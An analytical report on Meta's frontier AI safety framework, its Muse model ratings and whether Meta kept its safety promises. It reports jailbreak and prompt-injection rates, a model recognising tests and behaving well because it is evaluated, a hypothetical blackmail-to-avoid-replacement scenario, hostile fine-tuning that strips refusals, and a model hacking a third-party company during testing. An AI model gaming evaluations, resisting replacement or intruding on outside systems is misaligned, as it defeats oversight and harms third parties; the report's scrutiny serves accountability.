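Meta bases its ratings on threat scenarios, which describe how a model could help cause a catastrophe. In one, a small group with little or moderate skill learns to carry out complex laboratory work and makes a known chemical or biological weapon.

Under version 2, Meta tests a model before adding safeguards. Wang, as Chief AI Officer, and the company's Director of Alignment and Risk then give it one of three ratings:

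- Moderate or lower: the model has relevant abilities but could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario
- High: releasing the model could substantially contribute to a threat scenario
- Critical: merely continuing to develop the model could substantially contribute to one, or releasing it could "uniquely enable" one and Meta cannot reduce that risk under its release plan

A model must be a material factor in an outcome to "substantially contribute" to it, and the essential controlling factor to "uniquely enable" it. If the group in the example gets stuck on several steps and the model helps with them, the model has substantially contributed, even if a corrupt chemist could have helped too. If the group had no other way to succeed, the model uniquely enabled the attack.

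Each rating then triggers a set of measures, which Meta changed considerably between the two versions:

| Rating | Version 1.1: action | Version 1.1: access to the model | Version 2: action | Version 2: access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development | A small number of experts | Develop with safeguards | "Heightened access controls" |
| High | Do not release | A core research team | Deploy with safeguards | "Heightened access controls" |
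| Moderate (version 2: or lower) | Release | Depends on the release plan | Deploy | Depends on the release plan |

After adding safeguards, Meta assesses the residual risk. It can release a model initially rated "high" if it then rates the residual risk as moderate or lower.

### From "stop" to "proceed with safeguards"

Version 2 is a less straightforward retreat than it looks in the table, because the old instructions had exceptions. Meta wrote "Stop development" and "Do not release" in 2025 and neither in 2026. But in 2025 Meta said it would stop development only if it could not mitigate a critical risk. For a model at "high", the next step was to add safeguards until the risk fell to moderate, the level at which Meta released models.

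In version 2, Meta allows release only if "sufficient mitigations are defined, implemented and validated". This forbids the same releases as version 1's rule against releasing a model unless the safeguards work. For example, under either version, Meta could sell a model capable of breaking into corporate networks if a filter reliably prevented it from doing so for customers, but not without such a safeguard.

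The promise is therefore weaker, though not by as much as the new headings suggest. The clearest loss concerns access. The earlier version limited access to "a small number of experts", which an employee or auditor could check against the list of people with access. Version 2 requires Meta to "initiate protocols" for tighter controls, which could mean almost anything. The old headings also made stopping the default. An engineer who wanted to delay a launch could cite the rule "Do not release", and anyone who wanted to proceed had to explain why it no longer applied.

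Version 2 is also inconsistent about critical models. In one passage, Meta says it will continue development only after completing its risk assessments and using safeguards to reduce the risk to moderate or lower. In the table of thresholds, it requires only that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels", without defining acceptable. The table could permit much more than the first passage, which amounts to a pause, so a company in a hurry would have an obvious reason to prefer the table's wording.

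In other respects Meta made its rules stricter. Version 2 dropped a procedure from version 1.1 that could spare a model the critical rating. If a model could carry out a whole threat scenario, Meta would look for other barriers between that scenario and a real catastrophe. If it found any, it would add new scenarios to the framework and rate the model again. A model that could steal a company's secrets, for example, might get a lower rating because the thief would still need to sell them. Real barriers do protect people, but this procedure allowed Meta to change the test after seeing the result. Meta can still revise its scenarios under version 2.

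Meta also lowered its threshold for hacking skill. One scenario in version 1.1 involved breaking into a fully patched corporate network with state-of-the-art protection. In version 2, the target needs only typical security for its kind of organisation, provided the attack causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. Many organisations lack state-of-the-art protection, so a model could be dangerous to them long before it met the old standard.

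Meta also changed the baseline. In version 1.1, it considered only catastrophes that people could not already cause "with existing tools and resources". In version 2, it added "but without access to general-purpose AI", so it can no longer dismiss a danger on the grounds that another developer's AI already creates it. This addresses Tse and colleagues' worry about small increases in risk adding up.

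However, Meta's uplift studies compare a model's users with people who have textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". If existing models are already very helpful, a new one will show little uplift. Meta does not explain which baseline takes precedence when they lead to different conclusions. This matters for Muse Spark Open because people could already download stronger models when it came out.

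"More rigorous" therefore fairly describes the range of dangers that Meta now covers, but not the limits on what it may do after finding them. Version 2 also covers loss of control, which the Center for AI Policy had criticised the first framework for omitting. The timing looks bad, since Meta announced the looser headings on the same day as the first model it assessed under them. But version 1.1 also allowed Meta to release a model once safeguards had reduced its risk to moderate, so the change did not obviously permit a launch that the old rules would have prevented.

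### The numbers behind the ratings

In 2025, Meta wrote that the science of testing could not yet provide definitive numbers for uplift. Version 2 contains some numbers, and the most precise are for hacking.

Testers first give the model simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which it has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a system. Meta scores these by pass@10, the probability that the model succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts. If its chance of success on each attempt is p, then:

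pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10

Meta does further tests if the model reaches 75% in any category of challenge. On a single challenge, a model that succeeded on only 13% of its attempts would reach that level, because it would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.87^10 ≈ 0.75). This is a sensible way to screen for danger, because a hacker can try again after failing.

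A model that reaches 75% gets a provisional "high" rating, and Meta promises not to go ahead with the planned deployment until it has finished the harder tests. These include attacking a simulated network of several computers with ordinary defences. Meta would confirm the "high" rating if, for example, the model completed one such attack within ten attempts without setting off an alarm. This is one of the few places in the framework where someone with the test results could tell exactly when Meta had broken a promise.

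The standards for biological safeguards are looser. Meta's example of an acceptable standard uses BioTIER, a set of questions involving information that could help someone develop a biological weapon. The model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% when testers use typical methods of getting around its refusals. A model could therefore give unsafe answers to 60% of those attacks and still pass. An attacker with a 60% chance of success on each of three independent attempts would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once.

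Meta says it may require more when a model is more capable or its release is riskier, and it can add filters and account bans to a closed model. But 40% is a low minimum for what Meta calls an acceptance criterion, even an illustrative one.

To guard against loss of control, Meta focuses on preserving its ability to judge a model's safety before release and monitor it in operation. Meta tests a model more closely once it can, for example, consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours. Testers then examine whether the model can do the work of a senior research engineer, recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, or evade a monitor undetected.

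Meta also considers whether the model tends to misbehave. Its example standards are a score of at least 40% on MASK, an honesty test, and at most 50% on Agent Misalignment, a test of harmful behaviour by AI agents. Meta again calls these figures illustrative and subject to revision, so releasing a model that scored 39% on MASK would embarrass the company but would not clearly breach its commitments.

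### Preparedness reports

Meta decides for itself whether safeguards are "sufficient", so its promise to publish the evidence may be the most useful one in version 2. Meta says it will publish a preparedness report for every frontier release, closed or open. The report must include the risk ratings, the test results, the safeguards and the reasons for releasing the model. It should also disclose awkward findings, such as signs that the model cheats on tasks or that training has made its written reasoning less trustworthy. Meta went further in its April announcement, promising to say where its evaluations had fallen short and how it had closed the gaps.

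Some models may not need a report, because the promise covers only what Meta defines as "Frontier AI". A model qualifies if it took at least 10^26 operations to train. It also qualifies if it is reasonably likely to be either more capable in one of the risk areas than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models, or at least as advanced as a model that Meta has already judged dangerous without safeguards.

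The computing limit is high. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight in use for each token of text. Training Llama 3.1 405B on 15 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the limit. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion weights per token, so it would need roughly 400 trillion tokens to reach the limit in ordinary pretraining. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, but Meta's judgement of such a model's capabilities probably matters more than the computing limit. A small model such as Muse Ember could fall outside the definition unless it matched one that Meta had already found dangerous.

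Meta promises reports for both open and closed releases, and it defines a closed release as putting a model widely into its products. It treats a "limited deployment" to a few vetted outsiders as a separate category, so a powerful model that only selected partners could use might go without a public report, although Meta would still have to reduce its risks. The definition of a closed release also does not neatly fit a model that Meta sells only through an API, but Meta said in its April announcement that the standards cover API access.

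Meta promises to publish each report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment". Publishing on launch day would keep that promise and never publishing would break it, but the phrase gives little guidance about delays in between. Muse Spark 1.3 replaced 1.2 as the newest Spark model after 28 days, so a report that took a month could describe a model that customers were already replacing. In October, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open while saying that a full evaluation report would be "available soon", so it evidently doesn't think a full report has to come before release. Delay does more harm with an open release, because Meta can't withdraw the model if readers find a serious mistake in the report.

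Meta may also remove trade secrets and anything it has a legal reason to withhold. It promises to explain redactions as far as it can without creating "undue risk". Some redaction is justified, since a detailed account of a biological weapons test could teach people how to make such weapons. Trade secrets are a much broader category, and Meta could try to withhold much of the information about training by calling it a trade secret.

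### When a model changes

In version 2, Meta promises to update its report on a model "promptly" when circumstances materially change its risk assessment. Its examples include a major incident and a move from closed deployment to open release. Of Meta's promises, this one applies most directly to its current practice of selling a model first and publishing the weights later. It required Meta to reassess the risks when it opened Muse Spark 1.2.

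Before such a move, Meta also promises to run the kind of test OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, in which testers train the model on dangerous subjects to estimate the worst it could do. It promises the same test for any model customers can fine-tune on Meta's servers, even though Meta keeps the weights.

Smaller changes are harder to classify. A new tool or agent system can require a new report if it materially increases the model's dangerous capabilities. After a "non-material" change, the model keeps its risk rating and needs no new report. Meta said in October that Muse Wonder, then available to developers, would soon power parts of its personal agent, Muse. Meta would decide whether giving a model access to somebody's accounts for days at a time, rather than letting it answer one request, was a material change.

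Meta made a related promise about A/B tests, in which a small percentage of users try a model before everyone else. It will do a preliminary assessment before such a test if the model is likely to be more capable in a risk area than those it has already released or tested this way. The eventual preparedness report should include what the test revealed. Without this rule, a company could expose millions of people to a new model before assessing it, by treating the release as a test.

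### The model spec

Meta also promised to publish a model spec describing how it intends its frontier models to behave. The spec will cover honesty, following instructions and refusing requests, as well as whether a model accepts being shut down and avoids coercive attempts to gain power. Once the spec is public, Meta will test how well its models follow it and include the results in the preparedness reports.

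A spec helps outsiders tell a fault from a design decision. If Muse Wonder refused to discuss a medical treatment, a reader could check whether Meta had intended the refusal. Without a spec, the company could describe nearly any behaviour as intended after a complaint.

Meta wrote that it "will also publish" the spec but gave no deadline, and its duty to test models against the spec begins only after publication. A delay of a few weeks would be unremarkable, but if the spec were still unpublished when Meta's first annual review fell due in April 2027, the promise would seem to have meant little.

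### What happens inside Meta

Some of the new promises concern things that outsiders can hardly observe. Meta says it will regularly assess whether its own use of frontier models could cause a catastrophe, but it promises to send a summary to the relevant authorities only "as appropriate" and does not promise to publish it. It also promises faster updates after an "unprecedentedly rapid" increase in dangerous capabilities, but this does not cover an increase that is only as rapid as the last one.

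Meta promises to try to protect the weights of a "critical" model from theft and tampering "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Oddly, its requirement to protect a "high" model, which is less dangerous, has no such qualification. Version 1.1 had the same difference.

The first half of the phrase is reasonable, since no company can do what is technically impossible, but "commercially practicable" is more troubling. Suppose the only secure way to keep a critical model were to isolate it on computers without an internet connection, and this delayed a product by six months. Meta could call that impractical and choose a weaker measure. If protecting a model properly is impractical, that is a good reason to stop developing it, but the phrase lets Meta keep the model and protect it less.

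Employees are in the best position to notice such decisions. Meta already has a whistleblower policy, and in version 2 of the framework it said it "is developing further protocols" for reporting violations. These would let staff complain anonymously, receive updates on what happened and be explicitly protected from retaliation if they acted in good faith.

All such reports would ultimately go to Meta's internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. The last two also rate models and oversee their release, so a complaint that Wang had ignored a dangerous test result would go to Wang himself. The governance team would also see it, but version 2 does not give employees a way to reach the board without going through the people they may be complaining about.

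Naming those officials in version 2 was still an improvement, since in version 1.1 Meta said only that a "leadership team" would decide on releases. But Wang also leads the organisation that builds the models, so he has to judge the safety of products whose success he is responsible for.

### The board's role

Zuckerberg proposed a remedy for that conflict of interest in August 2026. In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he wrote that neither he nor anybody else should be the "sole decision-maker" on how to deploy superintelligence. Meta was therefore setting up a structure to give its independent board "the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models". The board would also review whether each release met those criteria.

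This would be a substantial change from version 2, under which Wang and the Director of Alignment and Risk confirm changes to the framework and the board has only general oversight of product and regulatory compliance. Under the new arrangement, executives who wanted to weaken a threshold would need approval from people who do not build the models.

The structure's effect depends on details that Zuckerberg left out. He wrote that Meta "is implementing" it but gave no completion date. He gave the board the power to approve the criteria, but only to *review* individual releases. He did not say whether the board could block a release or whether it had to review a model before launch, and for an open model a later review would be too late.

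Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta is a "founder-controlled company". Directors who owe their seats to his votes may hesitate to reject a product he badly wants to launch. They would also need technical advice from someone other than the team seeking approval, and the essay does not provide for any. Even so, if the directors had formally approved criteria, they would find it awkward to explain a release that violated those criteria.

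Outsiders could test the pledge if Meta published the criteria, the date the board approved them and its finding on each release. Without those records, they would have to trust the company.

In his essay, Zuckerberg recommended that the industry give the government early versions of new models, but he did not commit Meta to doing so alone.

### Which promises depend on keeping the weights

Meta would owe the public most of these things even if it opened every model:

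| Promise | What loosens it | Does Meta need to hold the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce high or critical risks before release | Meta judges what is "sufficient" | No |
| Publish a preparedness report | "In a timely manner"; redactions | No |
| Update the report when risks change | The change must be material | No |
| Publish a model spec and test models against it | No deadline | No |
| Assess risks from internal use | Authorities get a summary "as appropriate" | No |
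| Let staff report violations | Meta "is developing" the protocols | No |
| Update the framework at least every twelve months | Meta chooses the changes | No |
| Have the board approve criteria and review releases | No date; no stated power to block | No |
| Protect the weights from theft | "Commercially practicable" at critical | Yes |
| Monitor for malicious hacking | Covers Meta's own products | Yes, for control over all users |
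| Check and improve safeguards after release | No schedule | Yes, for fixes that reach everyone |

Meta also plans to let trusted security workers and scientists use model abilities that it withholds from others. It can enforce this restriction only while it controls access to the models.

Monitoring may conflict with another of Zuckerberg's promises. In April, Meta said that it used automated systems to watch live traffic for unexpected problems. In August, Meta's essay promised a "fully private mode" for personal agents, in which even the company could not see a user's information. This mode would protect people from Meta and from anyone who demanded their data, but also make it harder for Meta to notice someone using an agent to plan an attack.

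The two promises may be compatible. A filter could run inside the private system and refuse a dangerous request without showing it to anyone at Meta. But if the company had no access, it could not easily study patterns of suspicious requests across many accounts or give investigators the evidence. Zuckerberg wanted AI companies to help law enforcement identify people who misuse their systems, but he did not explain how that would work in private mode.

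Version 2 also doesn't include a promise to withdraw a model that turns out to be more dangerous than its tests suggested. Such a promise would make the most of Meta's control over a closed model, which it can switch off. Meta does promise to update the report promptly and maintain a programme for responding to incidents. But if it found a serious danger in Muse Wonder and kept selling the model while it looked for a solution, critics would struggle to point to a specific promise it had broken.

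## Has Meta kept its promises so far?

Meta has kept most of the promises that outsiders can check. It published long and fairly candid safety reports on its first closed models, and it resumed open releases as Zuckerberg had pledged. Its record is weakest on Muse Spark Open, the largest model it has let people download. In October 2026, Meta promised to publish a full evaluation report on that model "soon", and the report does not appear to have come out by early December. The report is late, but it is hard to call the delay a breach because Meta set no deadline.

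### When the reports came out

Meta promised to publish a preparedness report on every frontier release "in a timely manner". The table compares the date of each Muse release with the date of its safety document.

| Release (2026) | Safety document | Delay | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark, 8 April | Full report, 13–19 April | 5–11 days | Kept |
| Contemplating mode, announced 8 April | Full report, 3 June | Up to 56 days | Late, if users had it in April |
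| Muse Spark 1.1, 9 July | Full report, 9 July | None | Kept |
| Muse Spark 1.2, 5 August | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Muse Glimmer, 10 August | Model card with risk ratings | Probably none | Kept, if it needed a report |
| Muse Spark 1.3, 2 September | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Muse Wonder and Wonder Full, 12 October | Model card, 12 October | None | Probably kept |
| Muse Spark Open, 15 October | Model card, 15 October; full report promised | 51 days by 5 December | Late |
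| Muse Ember, 9 November, and 1.1, 8 December | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Meta's launch post, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), said on 8 April that full results were available in the company's safety report. But Williams (2026), in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break*, wrote on 20 April that Meta had released the 158-page report the week before. One edition is dated 28 April, so Meta probably revised the report after first releasing it. The delay was short, and Meta had given some results at launch, but anyone with the Meta AI app could use the model before outsiders could read the full case for releasing it.

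Contemplating mode, which has several AI agents work on a question in parallel, is harder to judge. Meta announced it on 8 April and said it would be "rolling out gradually". Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) followed on 3 June. In it, the company concluded that its safeguards were adequate and that it would "therefore release" the mode, which suggests the launch came after the report. Meta was on time if nobody had the mode until June, but any users who got it in April had it for up to eight weeks with no public report.

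Meta still has a reasonable defence of the delay, which probably did little harm. Under its framework, a new agent system needs a new report only if it materially increases the model's dangerous capabilities, and Meta found no new kinds of risk. The mode did raise the model's score on ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, from 87.3% to 93.7%. The share of dangerous biology requests that the model failed to handle safely also rose, from 2.0% to 4.6%. Meta did not repeat its tests of hacking with software tools, because people using the mode had no such tools. It assumed that the model's hacking ability was unchanged.

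Muse Spark Open is a more serious case, because Meta can't withdraw the model now that its weights are public. Meta published a model card with the weights on 15 October and said that a full evaluation report would be "available soon". Seven weeks later there was still no sign of it. Meta may have posted the report without announcing it, but a document meant to justify a release should be easy to find. Meta also had time to prepare, since Zuckerberg had announced in August that it would open this model, and it had published a full report on Muse Spark 1.1 on launch day. The model card may contain much of what Meta owes the public, so it is fairer to say that Meta is late in keeping its promise than that it has broken it.

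It is unclear whether Meta published preparedness reports on Muse Spark 1.2 and 1.3. It promised to publish one for any model at least as advanced as one it has already judged dangerous without safeguards. It judged Muse Spark 1.1 to be dangerous without safeguards, and both successors improved on that model, so the promise covers them. If Meta did not publish the reports, it broke its promise twice. However, it has renamed these reports before, from "Safety & Preparedness Report" to "Evaluation Report", and may have covered the later models under another name.

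The same rule may apply to Muse Ember despite its small size, because it scored only one point below Muse Spark 1.3 on the Artificial Analysis index. That index measures general ability, so Ember could still be much worse than Spark at biology or hacking, but Meta would need to show this before treating the model as exempt.

Meta linked to a model card in its launch post for Muse Wonder. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered the model's protections the next day. The card meets the promise if it includes the risk ratings and the reasons for the release as well as benchmark scores. Muse Glimmer, the small open model, also has a card with ratings. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* lists its chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower.

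### What Meta found in its own models

Meta rated each model before and after adding safeguards. These are the results from its three full reports:

| Model | Chemical and biological, before safeguards | Hacking, before safeguards | Loss of control | All areas, after safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | High | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Contemplating mode | High | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
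| Muse Spark 1.1 | High | High not ruled out | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |

The "High" rating is cautious. Meta wrote in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* that it was "unable to rule out" that the model could materially contribute to a chemical or biological attack. Meta had not shown that someone could build a weapon with the model's help.

Meta based the rating on two kinds of tests. The first kind covered scientific skills useful for both medicine and weapons. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, consists of questions about problems that arise in laboratory experiments with viruses. Muse Spark scored 49.7%, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had let anyone download a year earlier, scored 26.1%. The second kind covered "bottlenecks", the difficult steps that might stop someone from carrying out an attack.

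Meta then measured how well its safeguards worked. On BioTIER, the set of dangerous biology questions that Meta uses as an example in its framework, Muse Spark refused or answered safely 98.0% of the time. Meta's example of an acceptable minimum was 80%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.4%, GPT-5.4 75.4% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 59.2%. Muse Spark also refused 99.6% of requests for help with severe cyberattacks.

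Those figures are for direct requests. Muse Spark did worse against jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its refusals. Meta had another language model converse with Muse Spark and adapt its approach after each reply. The other model got Muse Spark to break Meta's content rules in 44.6% of cases, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Opus 4.6. These rules cover much more than weapons, so 44.6% is not the success rate for attempts to get help with a biological weapon. An outside team of human testers also found a handful of jailbreaks. Meta fixed most, but apparently not all, of them before launch.

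The model was also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. On a test called AgentDojo, these attacks succeeded 11.7% of the time against Muse Spark and 0.2% against Opus 4.6. Meta treated this result as a baseline for future products, because Muse Spark could not yet act through a user's other accounts and tools.

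By publishing these results, Meta kept its promise to disclose awkward findings. A company that wanted only good publicity would have stopped at the 98%. It also promised to explain how it closed the gaps, and three months later it reported large improvements. The figures below come from Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026):

| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that succeeded (StrongREJECT v2) | 25.2% | 0.5% |
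| Prompt injections that succeeded (AgentDojo) | 11.9% | 0.7% |
| Harmless requests refused (OR-Bench) | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| Honesty score (MASK) | 89.1% | 95.7% |
| Harmful behaviour by agents (Agentic Misalignment) | 47.7% | 1.1% |

The jailbreak figure for the original Muse Spark is 25.2% here but was 44.6% in the earlier report, so Meta presumably changed its method. The drop from 25.2% to 0.5% is therefore the fairer comparison. The newer model also refused fewer harmless requests, which is encouraging because a developer can make any model look safe by training it to refuse too much.

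### A model that noticed it was being tested

Relying on any of these results means assuming that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does with real users. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found reason to doubt this when it examined a version of Muse Spark from shortly before the launch. Muse Spark showed the highest rate of "evaluation awareness" that Apollo had observed in any model. Meta acknowledged in the launch post that the model's written reasoning often called a scenario an "alignment trap" and concluded that it should behave honestly because someone was evaluating it.

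Suppose a test gives an agent evidence that its employer plans to replace it, and an opportunity to blackmail the employer. If the agent declines because it suspects it is being tested, we learn little about what it would do in a real office.

Meta found evidence that this awareness had changed Muse Spark's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. According to Meta, none of the three measured dangerous capabilities or affected the decision to launch. The problem mostly arose in outside tests whose materials were public, so a model may have seen them during training. On Meta's private tests of dangerous capabilities, Muse Spark almost never mentioned that it might be in a test, and Meta found too little evidence to conclude that it was deliberately underperforming.

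This supports the "high" and "moderate" ratings, which depend mainly on what the model can do. It is less reassuring about how the model tends to behave, since several of the public tests measure that. Meta could also count Muse Spark's suspicions only when the model wrote them down. The company conceded that a sophisticated enough model could adjust its answers to make a whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone could not rule this out.

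This problem makes the results for Muse Spark 1.1 hard to interpret. Its rate of harmful behaviour on Agentic Misalignment fell from 47.7% to 1.1%. The earlier figure was just under the 50% that Meta's framework gives as an example of an acceptable maximum. Better training may explain the drop, but the newer model may also have been better at recognising what the testers wanted to see. Agentic Misalignment is a public test, and over the same period the model's score on a Google DeepMind test of situational awareness, which measures how well a model understands its own circumstances, rose from 29.3% to 55.1%. Meta's published figures aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

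PropensityBench, an evaluation built at the University of Maryland, adds some outside support. It puts a model under pressure, such as by limiting its resources, and records whether it chooses a dangerous tool over a safe one. It includes 5,874 scenarios and 6,648 tools. Muse Spark was less inclined to choose harmful actions than other leading models, according to the university's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model*. However, a model could do well on this test, too, because it recognises that a scenario is artificial.

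### Hacking and the August accident

The biggest change in risk between the two models was in hacking. The original Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the 40 "capture the flag" exercises in Cybench on a single attempt. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9%, which must have put it well past the level at which Meta's framework requires harder tests.

Muse Spark 1.1 did poorly on the harder tests. On CyScenarioBench, which simulates multi-stage attacks, it succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, compared with 26.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the testing company Irregular, describes an evaluation of the original Muse Spark on the same benchmark, and Meta's report lists that model's score as zero. Meta still decided that it could not rule out a "high" rating for 1.1, so it added safeguards. This was cautious, since Meta could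 have cited the low scores and kept the lower rating.

On 5 August, less than a month after the launch, Meta disclosed that one of its models, Muse Spark 1.1, had hacked another organisation during testing. Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) quotes a Meta statement saying the model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service". CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* counted the incident as the third such case at an AI developer in recent weeks.

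This was an accident, and Meta broke no testable promise, since it never promised that a model would not misbehave during a test. But the episode does show the limits of the benchmark scores, because a model that fails nearly every elaborate simulated attack can still get into a real system if it happens to find one weak spot.

The accident may also have obliged Meta to update the model's report, which it had promised to do promptly after any major incident that materially changes its assessment of the risks. Meta could argue that nothing material had changed, since it had already treated the model as potentially "high" for hacking. That argument is harder to make about the loss-of-control rating, because the model had attacked an outside company that was not supposed to be a target.

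### The other promises

| Promise | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Reduce high risks before releasing a closed model | Kept for the three reported versions, by Meta's own assessment |
| Explain what it leaves out of its reports | Kept |
| Resume some open releases | Kept |
| Publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 | Kept |
| Publish a model spec | Not yet due |
| Give the board power to approve release criteria | Not yet due |
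| Protect the weights from theft | Impossible to tell from outside |
| Monitor for misuse | Impossible to tell from outside |
| Assess risks from Meta's own use of its models | Impossible to tell from outside |

The August pledge is the easiest to check. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would resume some open releases, and Muse Glimmer came out on 10 August, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). The pledge was so loose that Glimmer alone would have satisfied it. Meta also kept its more specific promise to open Muse Spark 1.2. The open version has had extra safety training, but it is still the model Meta promised.

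Meta promised to publish a model spec, a description of how its models should behave, but does not appear to have done so. It set no deadline, so the spec isn't overdue. Meta seems to have much of the material already. For its July report on Muse Spark 1.1, it tested the model against a list of behavioural principles, including in situations where two principles conflict.

It is also unclear whether the board has begun its new role of approving release criteria. Two months after Zuckerberg announced that role, Meta released its most capable closed models and its largest open one within four days of each other. When it announced Muse Spark Open, Meta referred to its scaling framework but did not mention the board. The directors may have reviewed the release privately, or the approval structure may not have been ready. Either would be consistent with what Zuckerberg wrote, since he gave no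 date.

Meta has published very little about the security of its weights that outsiders could check. In the reports on Contemplating mode and Muse Spark 1.1, it described its approach as "multi-pronged" and "lifecycle-driven" and referred readers to the first report. It also withheld details of its safeguards against biological misuse because, it said, disclosure would weaken them. That is a good reason, but it means outsiders have to trust that the monitoring works. They can test whether a model refuses a question much more easily than whether Meta notices a customer who asks a hundred suspicious questions over a month.

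### Did Muse Spark Open meet the framework?

Meta says it has kept its promises. In its October announcement, the company wrote that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release" and that the results showed "strong safeguards". Whether Meta is right depends largely on what happens to those safeguards when someone retrains the model.

Muse Spark Open is derived from Muse Spark 1.2. All three earlier systems with full reports rated "high" for chemical and biological risk before safeguards, and Meta could not rule out a "high" rating for hacking in version 1.1. Version 1.2 was more advanced, so it probably rated "high" too, unless Meta had removed some of its dangerous knowledge. Under version 2 of the framework, Meta may release a model rated "high" only if safeguards reduce its risk to moderate or lower.

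For its closed models, Meta filtered the training data, trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, ran guardrails around the model, and monitored for users who repeatedly tried to misuse it. The guardrails and monitoring don't apply to people who download the weights. Meta measured the original Muse Spark's 98% score on dangerous biology questions on the deployed system, with the guardrails running, so the score doesn't show how the open version behaves on a private computer.

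Data filtering still works after a model is downloaded, because the model can't easily reproduce information it was never trained on. But Meta had filtered the original Muse Spark's training data and still rated the model "high" before applying its other safeguards, so filtering alone was not enough for that model. Meta has not announced stricter filtering for the open version.

The remaining safeguard is refusal training, which Meta strengthened before publishing the weights. This will stop a casual user who downloads the model and asks for help with a weapon, but it is unlikely to stop a determined one. Refusal training is less durable than data filtering, and Casper and colleagues found that several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning can defeat even strong safeguards that developers add after pretraining. Meta also supported the release with software for retraining the model, as PyTorch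 describes. That was reasonable, since adapting a model is one of the main reasons to want its weights, but it meant Meta had to plan for many people retraining the model.

Version 2 of the framework accounts for this by requiring Meta to test a maliciously retrained copy of a closed model before opening it. Meta did not mention such a test in its announcement, and it referred readers to the model card for detailed results. Its earlier reports don't settle whether it ran one. When it assessed Contemplating mode, Meta explicitly left out malicious fine-tuning because users had no access to the underlying model.

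The closest substitute is in the report on Muse Spark 1.1, for which Meta tested a "Helpful" version that had never gone through refusal training. This shows roughly what an attacker would have after removing the refusals, but not what they could add by training the model on, say, a collection of virology papers.

OpenAI ran the full test on its open model gpt-oss and reported that its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the work and concluded that the model, which started below OpenAI's "High" threshold, stayed below it after retraining. Meta would find it difficult to make the same argument, because its model was probably above Meta's own threshold to begin with, and retraining would not make it any less capable of causing harm.

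Meta has a better argument available, which is that people could already download models that were just as dangerous. Its first safety report contains some evidence for this. Meta compared Muse Spark with three open models, which it did not name, on the bottleneck tests:

| Bottleneck test | Muse Spark | Best of the three open models |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 |
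| Operational execution | 92.0 | 92.0 |

By April 2026, an open model equalled or beat Muse Spark on two of the three measures. If the stronger Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 are also better at these tasks, a criminal would gain little from Meta's release. But Muse Spark had improved too by October, so Meta would have to repeat the comparison with current models before relying on it. Meta would also have to compare retrained versions, since one model may be easier to make dangerous than another.

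It is unclear whether the framework permits this argument, because version 2 contains two baselines that conflict on whether to count existing AI models. The renamed framework that Meta used in October may have settled the question or changed the thresholds.

No outside group appears to have published a test of how Muse Spark Open behaves after hostile retraining. Apollo, Irregular, and the team of human testers who looked for jailbreaks before Muse Spark's launch all examined the original closed model. Because Muse Spark Open's weights are available, a well-funded laboratory could retrain it, repeat the public biology and hacking tests, and compare the results with those of Kimi K3.

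Outsiders cannot yet tell whether Muse Spark Open met the framework. The release looks fairly easy to justify if Meta may take into account the dangerous models already in circulation, and hard to justify if it must ignore them. The missing report matters because it should show whether Meta tested the model by retraining it before publishing the weights, and what Meta found. If the new framework still required that test and Meta skipped it, Meta broke a promise on 15 October, even if nobody ever uses the model to hurt anyone.

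## Can regulators enforce Meta's promises?

Regulators can enforce some of Meta's promises. California can fine a large AI developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework. The EU can require Meta to assess and reduce the risks of its most powerful models, whatever it has promised. These duties are nearly the same for open and closed models, though regulators can do much less about a dangerous model once people have downloaded the weights.

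### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, making the voluntary safety framework a legal duty. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties fall on frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, which is less than Meta takes in every day.

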